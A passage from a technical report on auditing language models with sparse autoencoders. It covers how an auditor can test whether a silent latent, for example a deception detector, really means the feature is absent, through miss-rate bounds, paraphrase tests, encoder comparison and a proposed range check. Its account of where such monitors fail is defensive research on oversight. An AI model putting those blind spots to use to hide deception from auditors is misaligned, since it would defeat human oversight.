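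The link from encoder theory to audit results is therefore inferred rather than measured. Interference, crowding or absorption could explain why the latents in these studies did not fire, but wrong labels, missing atoms or unsuitable prompts would have produced the same result. The comparison of eight SAE types found only a weak trend, but it used classifiers with 16 latents, so it is little evidence of how much the choice of encoder matters for a monitor that uses only one.

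The encoder's effect on the audit could be tested directly, because Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models and agent, and Goodfire has released its SAE. The test would keep the SAE's dictionary, recompute the codes with OMP or FISTA, and leave the rest of the audit unchanged. The tool processes only 50 prompts per model, so even a slow encoder would be practical. With 16 runs on each of 56 models, a difference of about five percentage points in the agent's success rate would be distinguishable from chance.

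## How can an auditor test whether a silent feature is really absent?

In most of the safety studies above, nobody could tell whether a latent stayed silent because its feature was absent or because the encoder missed it. The table lists checks that help tell these apart, starting with the one that takes the least work.

| Check | What it takes | What a good result supports | What it can't detect |
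|---|---|---|---|
| Known positives | A few hundred texts that contain the feature | A low miss rate on similar texts | Misses on other kinds of text |
| False alarms | A large sample of ordinary text, and people to review alarms | A manageable number of alarms | Misses |
| Paraphrases | A language model to rewrite the texts | Detection that doesn't depend on wording | Misses that affect every wording |
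| Other encoders | Over 100 times the computation per activation | A result that doesn't depend on one method | Errors that all the methods share |
| Range check | Three optimisation problems per activation | A result shared by all nearly optimal codes | A wrong dictionary |
| Other dictionaries | Training more SAEs | A latent that training finds repeatedly | Errors that every training run repeats |

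### Known positives

An auditor can run the encoder on cases known to contain the feature and count the misses. If the cases are independent and the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 cases, this chance is 5% when p is about 1%, so an auditor who finds no misses can be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most about 1%. One miss would raise this bound to about 1.6%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases without a miss.

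The bound applies only to cases like those tested. A deception latent that fires on 300 lies in fiction may still fail to fire on lies in emails, and absorption can cause this kind of gap. The cases also need to be independent. If the 300 texts are ten versions each of 30 originals, they may provide little more evidence than 30 independent cases, for which the bound is about 10%.

A feature's silence on the audited text also limits how common it can be there. If the encoder detects a fraction r of the feature's occurrences and the feature stays silent on N independent activations, its frequency is below about 3/(rN) with 95% confidence. With a million activations and 95% recall, that is about three in a million. Activations from neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the real bound is looser. A behaviour with a rare trigger could easily occur less often than this.

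Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, automated a version of the known-positives check. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts on which a latent fired, asked it for 10 similar ones, and counted how many activated the latent. In an SAE with a million latents for Gemma-2-2B, 1,347 of the tested latents had clear automatic explanations. Of these, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Human raters judged that 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent were indistinguishable from its real examples, so poorly generated texts don't explain most of the misses.

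Average sensitivity was lower in wider SAEs, falling from 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. These averages leave out many latents, because Tian and colleagues excluded those that fired too rarely or did not fire on shortened versions of the latents' own examples. Only 2,061 of the 10,000 latents they sampled from the widest SAE remained.

The method is also limited as an audit test because ten successes out of ten still allow a miss rate of up to 26%. The new texts also imitate texts on which the latent already fires, so they are unlikely to include a kind of deception that the latent always misses. An auditor therefore needs positive cases from an independent source, such as human-labelled transcripts.

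### False alarms

An encoder that reported a feature on every token would pass the known-positives check, so the auditor must also measure false alarms. Suppose a feature is present on one token in 100,000, and the encoder has 95% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In ten million tokens, the encoder would catch 95 of the feature's 100 occurrences and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

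For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 100,000. Confirming that rate takes about 300,000 independent tokens that lack the feature and raise no alarms. Ordinary text can easily supply these tokens, but someone has to read any text that raises an alarm to check that the feature is absent.

A slower encoder can recheck the activations that the fast encoder flags. At the speed reported earlier for OMP, it would process 10,000 activations in about a second. This could remove many false alarms, but it can't recover a feature that the fast encoder missed, because the slower encoder runs only on the flagged activations.

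### Paraphrases and near misses

Rewriting the known positives tests whether detection depends on their wording. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a latent in a TopK SAE on GPT-2 that was active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. With k = 128, rare latents (those active on 0.5 to 5% of inputs) stayed active only 47% of the time on held-out texts. Even these latents are far more common than one token in 100,000.

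Raising k improved reconstruction but made rare latents less reliable. On a separate set of texts, they stayed active on a paraphrase 65% of the time at k = 32 and 50% at k = 128, because their scores were close to the cut-off. Of the active latents nearest the cut-off, 94% went silent on the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. For example, one latent ranked 128th on the original text, the last active place at k = 128, but 155th on the paraphrase.

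When a latent is silent, an auditor can record its score and the cut-off along with the zero, which takes almost no extra work. A score just below the cut-off is a reason to run the slower checks. Even a low score doesn't prove the feature is absent, because interference can cancel the score of a feature that is present.

The 47% figure for GPT-2 may not apply to other audits. Huang and colleagues averaged the activations of all the tokens in a text before encoding them, although the SAEs had been trained on single tokens. Results also varied between models, with rare latents in the widest SAEs they trained staying active 93% of the time on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 65% on Gemma-2-9B. A change to the training objective raised the GPT-2 figure to 55% but did not help on Gemma.

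Tian and colleagues found the opposite trend, with slightly higher sensitivity in SAEs with more active latents. But most of the SAEs in their main test were JumpReLU SAEs, which don't fix how many latents can be active, so one can't displace another. They also filtered out the rarest latents. Both results may therefore be right.

Small additions to a text can change much of the code. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) put adjectives before a noun, as in "yellow shovel", and compared the latents active on the noun with and without them. Typically 20 to 60% of the original latents went silent. This is weaker evidence of missed features than a paraphrase test would give, because an adjective changes the meaning and some latents may have switched off correctly. Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption, lost latents similarly, so absorption is probably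 not the main cause.

Bolik and colleagues also applied the same encoder to earlier layers. In the middle of the model, it detected about 60% of the lost latents at an earlier layer. An auditor who finds a latent silent at one layer could therefore check earlier layers before concluding that the model never represented the feature.

### Where encoders disagree

An auditor can also keep the dictionary fixed, compute codes by thresholding, OMP and the LASSO, and read the texts where the codes differ on the audited feature. The auditor should use the same rule for negative coefficients in all three methods and keep the numbers of active atoms similar. Otherwise, many of the differences will come only from the settings.

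When two codes disagree about whether a feature is present, at least one of them is wrong. The pattern suggests where to look.

| Thresholding | Greedy | Convex | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Silent | Silent | Interference raised the score of an absent feature, or another atom absorbed a feature that is present |
| Silent | Active | Silent | A weak feature is present beside a strong one, as in example B |
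| Silent | Silent | Active | Two features of similar strength resemble a third atom, as in example A, or shrinkage let in an absent feature |

These patterns don't show which encoder is right, so someone still has to read the text. The share of texts where the encoders disagree isn't a miss rate, because it leaves out every case that all three miss.

When encoders share a dictionary, their agreement that a feature is absent is much weaker evidence than it would be if their misses were independent. Suppose three encoders each miss 10% of the feature's occurrences. With independent misses, all three would miss the same occurrence once in 1,000 times. But if half of each encoder's misses come from a bad atom in the dictionary, all three will miss together at least 5% of the time, or at least 50 times as often.

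The encoder swaps by Barin-Pacela and colleagues suggest that such shared errors are common. Methods can also share an error when the dictionary is correct, as OMP and basis pursuit do on the version of example B with two strong features.

### A range check

Each encoder returns one code, although other codes may fit almost as well. This report introduces a range check, which finds the smallest and largest coefficients the audited feature can have among all codes that fit exactly and are nearly as sparse as the best one. The check has been tested only on the small examples below.

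The auditor first runs basis pursuit to find S, the smallest possible coefficient sum. For the audited feature j, two more linear programs then find the minimum and maximum of zⱼ subject to

Dz = x, z ≥ 0 and Σzᵢ ≤ 1.05S.

If the feature's minimum coefficient across all nearly optimal codes is clearly above zero, every one of those codes contains the feature. If its maximum is zero, none does. If the range runs from zero to a positive value, an auditor can't tell from the activation and dictionary alone whether the feature is present.

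In example A, the exact codes have a d₂ coefficient of 0.8 − 0.6t and a coefficient sum of 1.8 + 0.329t. The 5% limit on the sum is 1.89, so t can be at most 0.27, and the d₂ coefficient lies between 0.64 and 0.8. The next table shows the same calculation for all four combinations of dictionary and strength from the worked examples.

| Third atom | True strength of d₂ | Methods that miss d₂ | Range within 5% | Result |
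|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in example A | 0.8 | OMP | 0.64 to 0.8 | Present |
| As in example A | 0.3 | Neither | 0.18 to 0.3 | Present |
| As in example B | 0.3 | Basis pursuit | 0 to 0.16 | Undetermined |
| As in example B | 0.8 | OMP and basis pursuit | 0 to 0.20 | Undetermined |

In the last row, OMP and basis pursuit both report d₂ as absent, but the range check correctly leaves open whether it is present. However, the true strength lies outside the range in both of the last two rows, because the true code's coefficient sum is 9% above the minimum in one and 20% in the other, and the tolerance is only 5%. An auditor who cared only about strengths above 0.5 would wrongly rule out d₂ in the last row.

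The check can also give a false alarm. In example B, the absent d₃ has a range of 0.20 to 0.43, so an auditor would wrongly conclude that it is present. With a tolerance of 10%, the range for d₃ includes zero and the range for d₂ includes its true strength of 0.3. Auditors should therefore report the range at several tolerances. A wider tolerance is more likely to include the true code, but it leaves more features undetermined.

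The range check combines two earlier ideas. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Tibshirani, 2012) used linear programming to bound each coefficient when several codes tie for the best LASSO objective. Exact ties are unlikely in a learned dictionary, so those bounds would usually shrink to a single value. *Multiple Equivalent Solutions for the Lasso* (Pantazis, Lagani and colleagues, 2017) allowed a small loss of accuracy instead of requiring exact ties. But it let only the coefficients that were already nonzero vary, so a silent feature would stay silent, whereas the range check lets every atom vary.

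Real activations are noisy, so an auditor would replace the exact fit with a limit on the reconstruction error. The problem remains convex, but the auditor then has to justify two tolerances. The check also depends on the dictionary being correct, so a wrong atom can produce a narrow range around a wrong answer.

### An optimal code can still be wrong

With convex methods, an auditor can check on each input whether the algorithm has reached the minimum. For the non-negative LASSO, the residual's projection must equal λ on every active atom and be no larger than λ on every inactive one. An auditor can use this test to detect whether FISTA stopped too early. A one-pass encoder has no comparable test, because it doesn't minimise an objective for each input.

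With λ = 0.1, the LASSO code for example A passes the test. Its first three atoms are active, and the residual's projections onto the four atoms are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.04. The code for example B also passes, with projections of 0.1, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.05, even though it leaves out d₂, which is present. The test can therefore rule out a numerical error, but it can't rule out that the code missed a feature.

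### Looking for the feature in another SAE

None of these checks can find a feature that has no usable atom. An auditor can train more SAEs on the same activations and look in each for a latent that matches the feature. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Lim, Dasari and colleagues trained three TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M for each value of k, changing only the random starting point. They counted a latent as stable if both other SAEs had an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. About 64% of latents were stable at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and 3% at k = 256.

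Lim and colleagues could also predict from a single SAE which latents would be stable, with an AUROC of 0.87, which would avoid repeated training. The best single predictor was how similar a latent's atom was to its ten nearest neighbours. Latents with more similar neighbours were more stable, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected. They tested the predictor only on latents that fired at least 100 times in 1.3 million tokens, so its accuracy for a feature that fires on one token in 100,000 is unknown.

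A feature may be present in an SAE even when no single latent matches it. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but some reappeared in almost none. These unstable latents fired less than half as often as the stable ones, so rare features may be especially hard to match. As a group, however, the unstable latents covered much the same part of activation space in every SAE. One SAE may therefore use several latents to represent what another represents with one, so an auditor should look for a matching group of latents as well as a single match.

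An auditor matching latents between two SAEs should compare both their atoms and the texts on which they fire. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, proved that two latents can have identical atoms and never fire together, or perpendicular atoms and always fire together, even when both SAEs reconstruct every activation exactly. For example, one SAE's deception latent could fire only on fiction and another's only on emails, even though their atoms are identical.

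Weakly active latents account for a large share of the differences between SAEs. Suvorikova and colleagues ranked latents by their average squared activation. The lowest-ranked group, which contributed about 10% of the total, accounted for 28 to 40% of the measured mismatch. In a simulation where a few rare documents had a large effect, the researchers' 95% confidence intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. An auditor who matches latents for a rare feature should therefore not rely on the usual error bars.

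### Can benchmarks identify a reliable SAE?

Choosing a good SAE could save an auditor some of this work, but some benchmark scores are an unreliable guide to which SAEs are good. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested six measures from SAEBench, the standard collection, and advises against two of them, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP). SCR measures whether switching off latents removes a misleading clue from a classifier. TPP measures whether switching off one concept's latents leaves the classifiers for related concepts intact. At some settings, both scores fell as SAEs trained for longer. On synthetic data, SCR also ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of 35 trained ones.

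The most reliable measure was sparse probing over 113 classification tasks. The scores barely changed when Chanin repeated it on one SAE with different random seeds. Based on that variation, a single comparison can distinguish two SAEs only if their scores differ by at least about 0.4 percentage points with one latent per classifier, or 0.8 points with five. BeFOND led BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B by 1.6 points with one latent but only 0.3 points with five, so the five-latent result could be noise.

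Even a reliable score may be weak evidence about the dictionary. In Chanin's synthetic tests, classifiers using 16 latents detected single features with over 99% accuracy for almost every trained SAE, but the average cosine similarity between the SAEs' atoms and the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. On real activations, the partly random SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* scored almost as well as fully trained ones. An auditor who watches one latent for one rare feature still needs examples known to contain that feature, however well the SAE scores on benchmarks.
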